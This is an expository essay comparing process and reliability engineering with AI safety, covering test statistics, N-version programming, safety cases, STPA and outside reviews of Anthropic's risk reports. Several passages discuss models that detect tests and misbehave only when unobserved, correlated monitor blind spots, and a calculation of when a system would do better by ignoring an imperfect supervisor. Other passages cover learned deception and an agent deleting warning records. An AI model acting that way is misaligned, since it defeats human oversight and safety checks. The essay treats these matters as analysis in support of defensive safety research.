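Bainbridge's "impossible task" closely resembles the problem of scalable oversight, since people cannot check every decision in either case. She also proposed that computers should make decisions in ways people can follow. Some alignment researchers similarly try to keep a model's reasoning readable, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

When a plant operator misses an alarm, the controller does not change. But developers train AI systems on people's judgements, so an error that people make repeatedly can become part of a system's behaviour. Better safeguards around the finished model would not remove it from the model.

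For the process industry, IEC required a manual means of shutting the plant down, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the shutdown system's logic, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. After a shutdown, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. An AI agent may have no safe state. Stopping one halfway through moving a company's database, for instance, could do more damage than letting it finish. Bainbridge made the same point about an aircraft in flight, which the crew must stabilise because they cannot shut it down.

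Alignment researchers also worry that a system pursuing an objective may do better by preventing people from switching it off. One proposed solution is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that a person's decision to stop it gives it useful information. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting a perfect supervisor decide is worth 6, because the supervisor stops every bad action. With a supervisor who catches only 13.6% of bad actions, deferring is worth about 2.5. If that supervisor also stops one good action in ten, the value falls to 1.9, so the system would do better by ignoring the supervisor. Poor human supervision therefore weakens the argument that an uncertain system will accept being stopped.

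In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, writes that AI safety tries to make the system trustworthy, while process safety tries to keep the plant safe even when the system is not. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since some alignment researchers also design safeguards around models they do not trust. Koelemij would let AI optimise a plant but never change its shutdown logic or trip settings. That rule is easy to apply to a reactor, where an independent device can measure pressure without understanding why the AI opened a valve, but nothing comparable measures whether a piece of advice is honest.

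The comparison with plant equipment breaks down when it comes to testing. If a shutdown valve sticks on average once in 50 years and engineers test it every year, a fault lasts about half a year before a test reveals it. The valve is therefore out of action about 1% of the time, which is one way to arrive at the figure of one failure in a hundred. The calculation assumes that a valve that would stick in an emergency also sticks in the test, which is reasonable because being watched does not change how a valve behaves.

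Some AI models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. If a model misbehaves only when it detects none, a thousand tests without a failure could leave its failure rate in real use unknown, and testing it more often would not help. If one copy of such a model supervises another, both might also respond to the same sign. This would be the kind of shared cause that made the plant's accident rate eleven times as high.

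## How much testing would show that a learned component is reliable?

Even a component that behaves the same way in tests as in use may fail too rarely for anyone to measure its failure rate. The best-known requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

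### The 3/λ rule

The failure rate λ is the average number of failures per hour, mile or task. If the rate is constant and failures are independent, the reliability over a time t, which is the probability of no failures in that time, is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A component with a rate of 0.001 per hour therefore has a 90% chance of getting through 100 hours.

Suppose engineers test a component for T hours and it never fails. If its true rate were λ, the chance of such a clean test would be e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, they need this chance to be at most 5%:

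e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Engineers who want to claim a given average time between failures must test the component for three times that long without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 4.7 times the claimed average.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free testing with one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
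| One in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

"95% confidence" here means that a component with a failure rate of λ or worse would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the component's failure rate is below λ, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

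Software does not wear out, so its failure rate depends on how often people give it inputs it handles wrongly. If a program fails on 1% of long documents and never on short ones, someone who uses it only on long documents sees one failure in 100 uses, while someone who gives it one long document in every 100 sees one failure in 10,000 uses. Reliability engineers describe a pattern of use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the software's inputs and operating conditions. The 3/λ rule applies only if the tests follow the users' profile.

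### Debugging and good practice

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around these numbers. They worked at NASA, where a typical requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

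One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the debugging process. As programmers fix faults, the program fails less often, and a reliability growth model projects this trend forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and found that the program would meet NASA's requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

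Littlewood and Strigini explained that debugging gives diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. They cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long test.

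They also found too little support in other kinds of evidence. If a company's development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is only 92%. A bridge builder can gain confidence by designing for twice the expected load, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can give correct answers for 1,000 and 1,002 but crash on 1,001.

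Some complex software, such as the program in American telephone switches, has proved extremely reliable, but people learned this from years of operating many copies. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion was about what anyone could show before the software was used. The two 1993 papers agree closely, but they were not independent, because Butler and Finelli quoted earlier work by Littlewood.

Butler and Finelli identified one exception, a system that receives only one input a day in use. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can cover the million years in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controllers handle ten or more inputs a second, but it will matter for language models.

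### Self-driving cars and prior evidence

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/λ rule, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

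In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly because there was no reason to assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years and the 275 million miles about five months. But customers will usually own a fleet of that size, so the public would be doing the testing, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it sold the cars.

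In the same exchange, Strigini wrote that he and Littlewood had already made this argument in 1993. His own objection to Kalra and Paddock's version was that it ignores everything about a car except its mileage, even though nobody builds a self-driving car without other reasons to think it is safe.

Bayesian statistics can include those reasons. Engineers start with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But nobody knows enough to fill in a whole distribution, so engineers have to make up parts of it, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on those parts.

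*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then finds which of the prior distributions that fit this statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

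Let p be the highest acceptable death rate, ε the lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their confidence that they achieved it. If nobody dies during testing, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, where a car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

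odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A starting confidence of θ = 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the number of miles needed is n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
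| 95% | 0 |

Engineers who start with 50% confidence need almost the same mileage as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Starting at 90% cuts the mileage to a quarter, but then the engineers had most of their final confidence before any test driving. The method's benefit therefore depends on how well they can justify their initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, much like the backup controller in Sha's Simplex architecture.

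The saving disappears if someone dies during testing. The method then assumes the worst case, in which a car that meets its goal is so nearly perfect that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet its goal. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles. A standard Bayesian analysis that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

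Software updates can also require a lot more testing. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles. At 80% they need about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because they have replaced their 90% confidence in the original goal with a weaker 80% belief that the update did no harm.

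All these figures depend on treating each mile as an independent trial, although neighbouring miles share road and weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated. It also treats self-driving software differently from reactor shutdown software, which engineers can sometimes hope is fault-free.

### Programs that fail together

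If testing can't show that one program is reliable enough, engineers might have several teams each write a version and take a majority vote of the outputs, as in Sha's model. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Testers could measure the reliability of each version in a reasonable time and use the results to calculate the reliability of the majority vote. Engineers developed this idea as N-version programming in the 1970s and 1980s.

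*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

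Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The average failure rate was 0.0007. But on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would be less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

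People tend to make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Littlewood and Strigini add that programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on its own random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 runs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million runs, but they do so once in 10,000.

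Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults that made versions fail together and concluded that small differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these shared failures. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence that using several versions instead of one gives some gain in reliability, though engineers disagreed on how much to expect.

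A long test in which versions never fail together would not show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then calculate that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it really is.

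The same problem arises when AI developers use several models to check one another. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. Several programs from a single model probably have more in common than programs by students at two universities, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If two monitoring models each miss 1% of dangerous actions, developers can't assume that only one in 10,000 will get past both.

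Knight and Leveson also criticised a plan to save money on testing by running two versions of a program on many inputs and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed. Developers who treat agreement between models as a sign of a correct answer make the same assumption. Disagreement is more informative, and Swedish State Railways used it in the Gothenburg area, where it ran two signalling programs and the signals turned red if their results differed.

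### Early assessments of neural networks

Neural networks posed a further difficulty because engineers could not check them against a detailed design. In the 1990s, researchers at Aston University worked with Lloyd's Register on guidelines for assessing neural networks and tried the guidelines on two applications. Nabney, Paven and colleagues concluded in *Practical assessment of neural network applications* that assessors could evaluate a network as a statistical method for recognising patterns, but the technology needed more standardisation and its developers needed better working practices.

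In 2001 HSE published a broad review of neural networks in safety-related industrial uses. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, which cites the review, says that networks in medicine, industrial control and defence had only advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing argument that they were safe. Limiting a network to advice reduces the reliability it needs, as long as the people receiving the advice can recognise when it is wrong, and Bainbridge had already given reasons to doubt that they can.

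By 2025, when the National Academies published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, engineers were applying deep learning to self-driving vehicles, avionics and medical imaging. The report defines safety as keeping risk below the level that society tolerates in a particular setting. That risk can be very low. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. But the report points out that the usual safety methods, including the safety case, rely on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. The operational profile expresses this condition, which is hard to meet with a component chosen because it can handle varied surroundings.

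### Reliability statistics for language models

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, so they can apply Butler and Finelli's exception. To show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one in a million conversations, they need about 3 million conversations with no dangerous answers, which they can easily run. Choosing the conversations and judging the answers is harder.

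In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues applied the older definition of reliability to language models. They define it as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. Their method uses a range of prior distributions, as conservative Bayesian inference does, and produces a range of estimates. It also uses results on one type of task, such as programming in one language, to inform estimates for related types, such as programming in another.

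The profile can matter more than the model. In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If these scores were exact and tasks were independent, two users would have very different experiences:

| Share of questions from the easier set | Success on one task | Ten tasks in a row without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 26% |
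| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that most benchmarks cannot support claims about reliability because they serve a different purpose. Engineers choose difficult and unusual cases when they want to find faults, but they need cases that represent a system's intended use when deciding whether to accept it. Benchmarks made of hard problems are closer to fault-finding tests. Testers can still use hard cases to estimate reliability if they know how much more often those cases appear in the test than in use and weight them less to compensate, but they rarely know this for a general-purpose chatbot.

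Even a good list of tasks leaves out variation that users would hardly notice. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another old model, by up to 76 percentage points. A test that presents each task in only one format cannot measure how often users will happen to choose a format that makes the model less accurate.

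Someone also has to judge the answers, and subtly wrong medical advice is easier to miss than a crash. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the required 3 million conversations become 6 million. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of conversations will reveal it. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and Zhao warns that agreement among such judges cannot reveal a bias that they share. Knight and Leveson's finding therefore also applies to the people and models that judge the answers.

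Conversations may not be independent trials either. If testers collect m responses from each conversation and the outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of ρ, then n responses contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 conversations of 20 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 responses are worth only about 190.

Zhao illustrates a proper reliability claim with an imaginary chatbot that answers questions about bills. The company will accept the chatbot only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. Testers estimate a rate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept it yet. The claim would cover only one version of the service and one group of customers. Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

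Neither approach yet covers AI agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task begins in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. But an agent that deletes a file or sends an email changes the conditions for everything it does next. Testers might therefore have to treat a whole project as a single trial, and running 3 million projects would be much more expensive than running 3 million conversations.

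The 3/λ rule gives the least protection against deliberate misuse. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in ten million ordinary requests. It has about a 74% chance of passing a test of 3 million requests, and the claim that it fails less than once in a million would be true. But an attacker can search for a request that works, then reuse and share it, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for anyone who uses it. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim, which needs adversarial testing and an argument about the worst case.

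## Did safety cases and hazard analysis reach AI by borrowing?

To argue that a chatbot can withstand attackers, researchers have to combine test results with reasoning about what the attackers might do. Safety engineers already had a standard form for such arguments, called the safety case, and AI researchers openly borrowed it. They also borrowed hazard analysis, the methods engineers use to work out what could go wrong.

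### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a checkable argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since 1992, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The official inquiry concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve.

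Suppose a chemical plant wants an AI agent to approve maintenance jobs. The main claim of the safety case might be that no approved job will release toxic gas. Engineers could support it with two smaller claims: that the agent approves a job only if the gauges show the equipment is empty, and that the gauges are accurate. Tests of the agent would be evidence for the first, and calibration records for the second.

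Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) requires that a case's smaller claims, if true, guarantee the main one. The plant's argument fails this test because an operator might refill the equipment after the agent has approved the job. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater, and whoever writes the case must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk.

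They also ask how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the agent follows its rules when nobody is watching, and that a rule-following agent would always pass a certain test. A pass should raise their confidence to 99.4% if a rule-breaking agent would pass only 5% of the time, but only to 90.5% if it could usually recognise the test and would pass 95% of the time.

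Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument from design stronger than one from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Engineers rarely have an argument from design for a trained model, because they don't understand in detail how it works.

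### STPA for a maintenance agent

Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a way of finding gaps like the refilled equipment. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. For the maintenance agent, an analyst would go through these steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the plant.
2. Find the hazards that could lead to them. A crew might open equipment that contains toxic gas, or the plant might run without a working safety device.
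3. Draw the control structure. Managers set the agent's rules, the agent approves jobs, crews carry them out and operators run the plant. Gauges, crew reports and a maintenance database supply the feedback.
4. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard questions for this.
5. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and write a constraint to prevent it.

For the action "approve a job", the last two steps might produce this table:

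| Question | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could approving be unsafe? | The agent lets a crew open a pump full of gas | A blocked gauge reads zero | Two independent measurements must agree |
| Could not approving be unsafe? | The agent keeps postponing repairs to a shutdown valve | Its training rewarded uninterrupted production | An engineer reviews every delay to safety equipment |
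| Could the timing or order be wrong? | The agent approves a restart before a crew has refitted a safety valve | The pump and the valve have separate permits | The agent must check all open permits for connected equipment |
| Could the action last too long or stop too soon? | A permit stays valid after conditions have changed | The next shift doesn't know about it | Permits expire unless both shifts renew them |

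The third row resembles the Piper Alpha accident. Only the second row has a cause in the agent's training, so a better-trained model would still need the other three constraints. STPA does not estimate how often any of this would happen, and it can miss a hazard if the analysts leave an important person or connection out of the control structure.

### How the methods reached AI

Engineers were writing about the assurance of AI long before AI safety became a research field. Bloomfield and Rushby had each published on it by 1988, Rushby in a report for NASA. AI safety researchers were drawing on safety engineering by 2013, when Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published a paper on safety engineering for artificial general intelligence. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini list that paper among 13 works that connect AI safety with safety engineering.

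Their list also includes a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks had co-written the 2016 baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. His textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) places AI safety within the broader context of safety engineering. His reading list includes Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which traces many disasters to complex systems whose parts are tightly linked.

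Safety cases for the most advanced models followed in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four types of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In November, Bloomfield and Rushby presented their critique at a conference of Britain's AI Safety Institute. A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one.

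STPA reached AI at about the same time. In 2024 Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon adapted it to AI systems and found its main steps needed only a few changes. Risk modellers at the AI Safety Institute also started from one of Leveson's diagrams when studying how people might lose control of AI. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might work against its developer.

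AI researchers seem to have borrowed all of this rather than developed it independently. They kept the engineers' terms and cited their books, and some of the engineers took part in the work. Leveson had already borrowed STPA's controllers and feedback loops from control theory before STPA reached AI.

### Does safety belong to the model or to the system?

Some engineers think that AI researchers borrowed too little. Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, made this case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. The report defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe objected that this definition leaves out the users and organisations around the software, where many hazards arise.

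Dobbe applied Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. An accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority, while pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe concluded that nobody can call a model safe without considering where and how people will use it. He therefore called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggested simpler, specialised models for many safety-critical jobs.

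Bloomfield and Rushby also want assurance of the whole system, but they see more room for technical protection. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the safety case. In their account, software has contributed to modern aircraft accidents because its safety requirements were flawed, never because engineers failed to verify that it met them. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, engineers had not adequately addressed the danger that a single faulty sensor would make the software push the nose down.

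They found that corporate and national AI safety frameworks paid little attention to these earlier steps. The frameworks relied on weak tests such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model afterwards. By their count, even Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal for mathematical guarantees about AI systems, covered only three of the eight steps. It left out hazard analysis, validation of requirements and the overall safety case, which they consider the hardest and most important. They recommend surrounding a model with simple guards that engineers can verify, much as Sha did with unverified controllers.

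Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report calls for system safety approaches, although not in its summary, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. A developer of a general-purpose model can't analyse every plant, hospital and office that might use it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest working through representative applications in detail. They also point out that aircraft makers expect good metal and well-tested code whatever the part is for, so there is still a place for work on the model itself.

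A stronger reply is that a capable agent can change the system around it. A blocked gauge misleads the maintenance crew, but an AI agent with access to the maintenance database could also remove the record that would have warned the next shift, or persuade a manager to ignore a second gauge. The plant's safety then depends partly on the model's aims, so work on those aims can't wait until every use is known. This doesn't refute Dobbe, because an analyst can include the agent's database access in the control structure and restrict it. But the analyst needs to know something about the model's behaviour to decide how strict to be.

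### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini worry that AI safety could borrow too much from safety engineering. Under what they call the "Engineering Conception," research counts as AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering. This would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. They fear that funders would then neglect such work and governments would not consult the people who do it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy.

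Perhaps few people hold the view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini attack. They acknowledge that some of the authors they list claim only that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. Their main example of the stronger view is a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which they say "suggested" it.

They may also define engineering too narrowly. Leveson's definition of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes management, law, political processes and the licensing of critical systems, so a licensing scheme for AI models would fit it. Philosophical arguments about what any intelligent agent would want fit less well because they don't analyse a particular system, though they can help an analyst decide what to look for.

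Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They are right that valves and gauges don't pursue goals. But STPA already covers human controllers, who do have goals and sometimes break rules, and Mylius's study extended it to an AI agent that might do the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition is still better for deciding whose research counts, because it allows researchers to use STPA and leaves room for problems that engineers have not yet learned to analyse.

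### A refinery engineer's view

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares AI companies with the oil industry. Its author had worked in reliability and risk assessment at ExxonMobil. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI.

Refineries sort risks by likelihood and severity on a grid called a risk matrix. The engineer roughly estimates that the largest risk refineries routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For AI, the engineer used the median answer from a 2023 survey of experts, a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction. The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would quit if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

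The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together they would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which is at least 17 times Compton's limit.

These numbers are much weaker than those on a refinery's risk matrix, because refinery engineers can draw on decades of equipment failures, while the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. The engineer also admits that the survey figure covers the whole field, while a risk matrix usually covers one source of risk over one year. Still, the comparison shows how far the experts' risk estimates exceed what other industries accept.

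The essay is more useful on hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until an emergency. Similarly, if a model deceives people in a test, its developers can see the failure and investigate. But training the model to pass that test may teach it to deceive without getting caught, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

The engineer also complained that no major AI developer had published a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Bowman and colleagues had come close two months earlier, but they stated their conclusion in words, whereas a refinery would usually give at least a rough number.

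### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tests how well such an argument holds up under outside review. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, resembles a safety case. Anthropic supported its conclusion with eight numbered claims, including these:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
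- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
- If such misalignment exists anyway, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

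Anthropic gave four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and the results of an alignment assessment. A single cause could undermine several of these reasons, just as it can defeat several of a plant's layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would weaken both the assessment and the experience with earlier models.

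METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which is Clymer's argument from inability, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't rely on it for long.

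They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The doubt about detection is a serious defeater, because evidence that would look much the same if the risk were higher does little to show that the risk is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

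Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risk of AI systems automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this risk in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's reviewers had extensive non-public data for the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

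The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet verify such arguments properly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or disprove. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but a phrase like "somewhat likely" is hard to disprove. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. An engineer writing a safety case for a pressure vessel can cite an agreed test of its strength, but METR had no comparable test to hold Anthropic to.

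## How few citations cross between these fields?

AI researchers credited the engineers behind safety cases and STPA, but machine learning researchers long overlooked the work on watermarks. A few striking cases like these can't show how rarely engineers and alignment researchers cite one another. Measuring that would require tracing every reference in a large set of papers from each field and comparing the number that cross between fields with the number expected by chance. Three large studies have each done part of this, but for other groups of fields.

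### Studies of neighbouring fields

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers and their authors into AI safety and AI ethics, which studies problems such as biased or unaccountable decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field.

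That figure is higher than either side's own figure, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a link between the sides counts once in the total but lowers both sides' figures. The three percentages imply that, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would have been between the two sides.

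More than 85% of the connections between the two sides came from 5% of the papers. But people can read and use the work of researchers they never write with. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, so their 83.1% is not a citation rate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to measuring citations. They used a language model to check whether each of 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, referred to the other field. The model classified 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers as never doing so. Most of the rest mentioned the other field only in passing. Only 163 papers, under 5%, discussed the other field's positions in any depth or argued that the two fields' concerns were connected.

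The two researchers checked the model's scores for depth of engagement by scoring 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they first reached 0.48 for one score and 0.38 for the other. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them. The higher figures therefore don't measure independent agreement.

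Their percentages also measure something different from a count of references. Suppose 100 alignment papers have 50 references each, and each paper cites exactly one engineering work. All of the papers then cite engineering, but only 2% of their references are to engineering works. Someone could use the first figure to argue that the fields are in close contact and the second to argue that they ignore each other.

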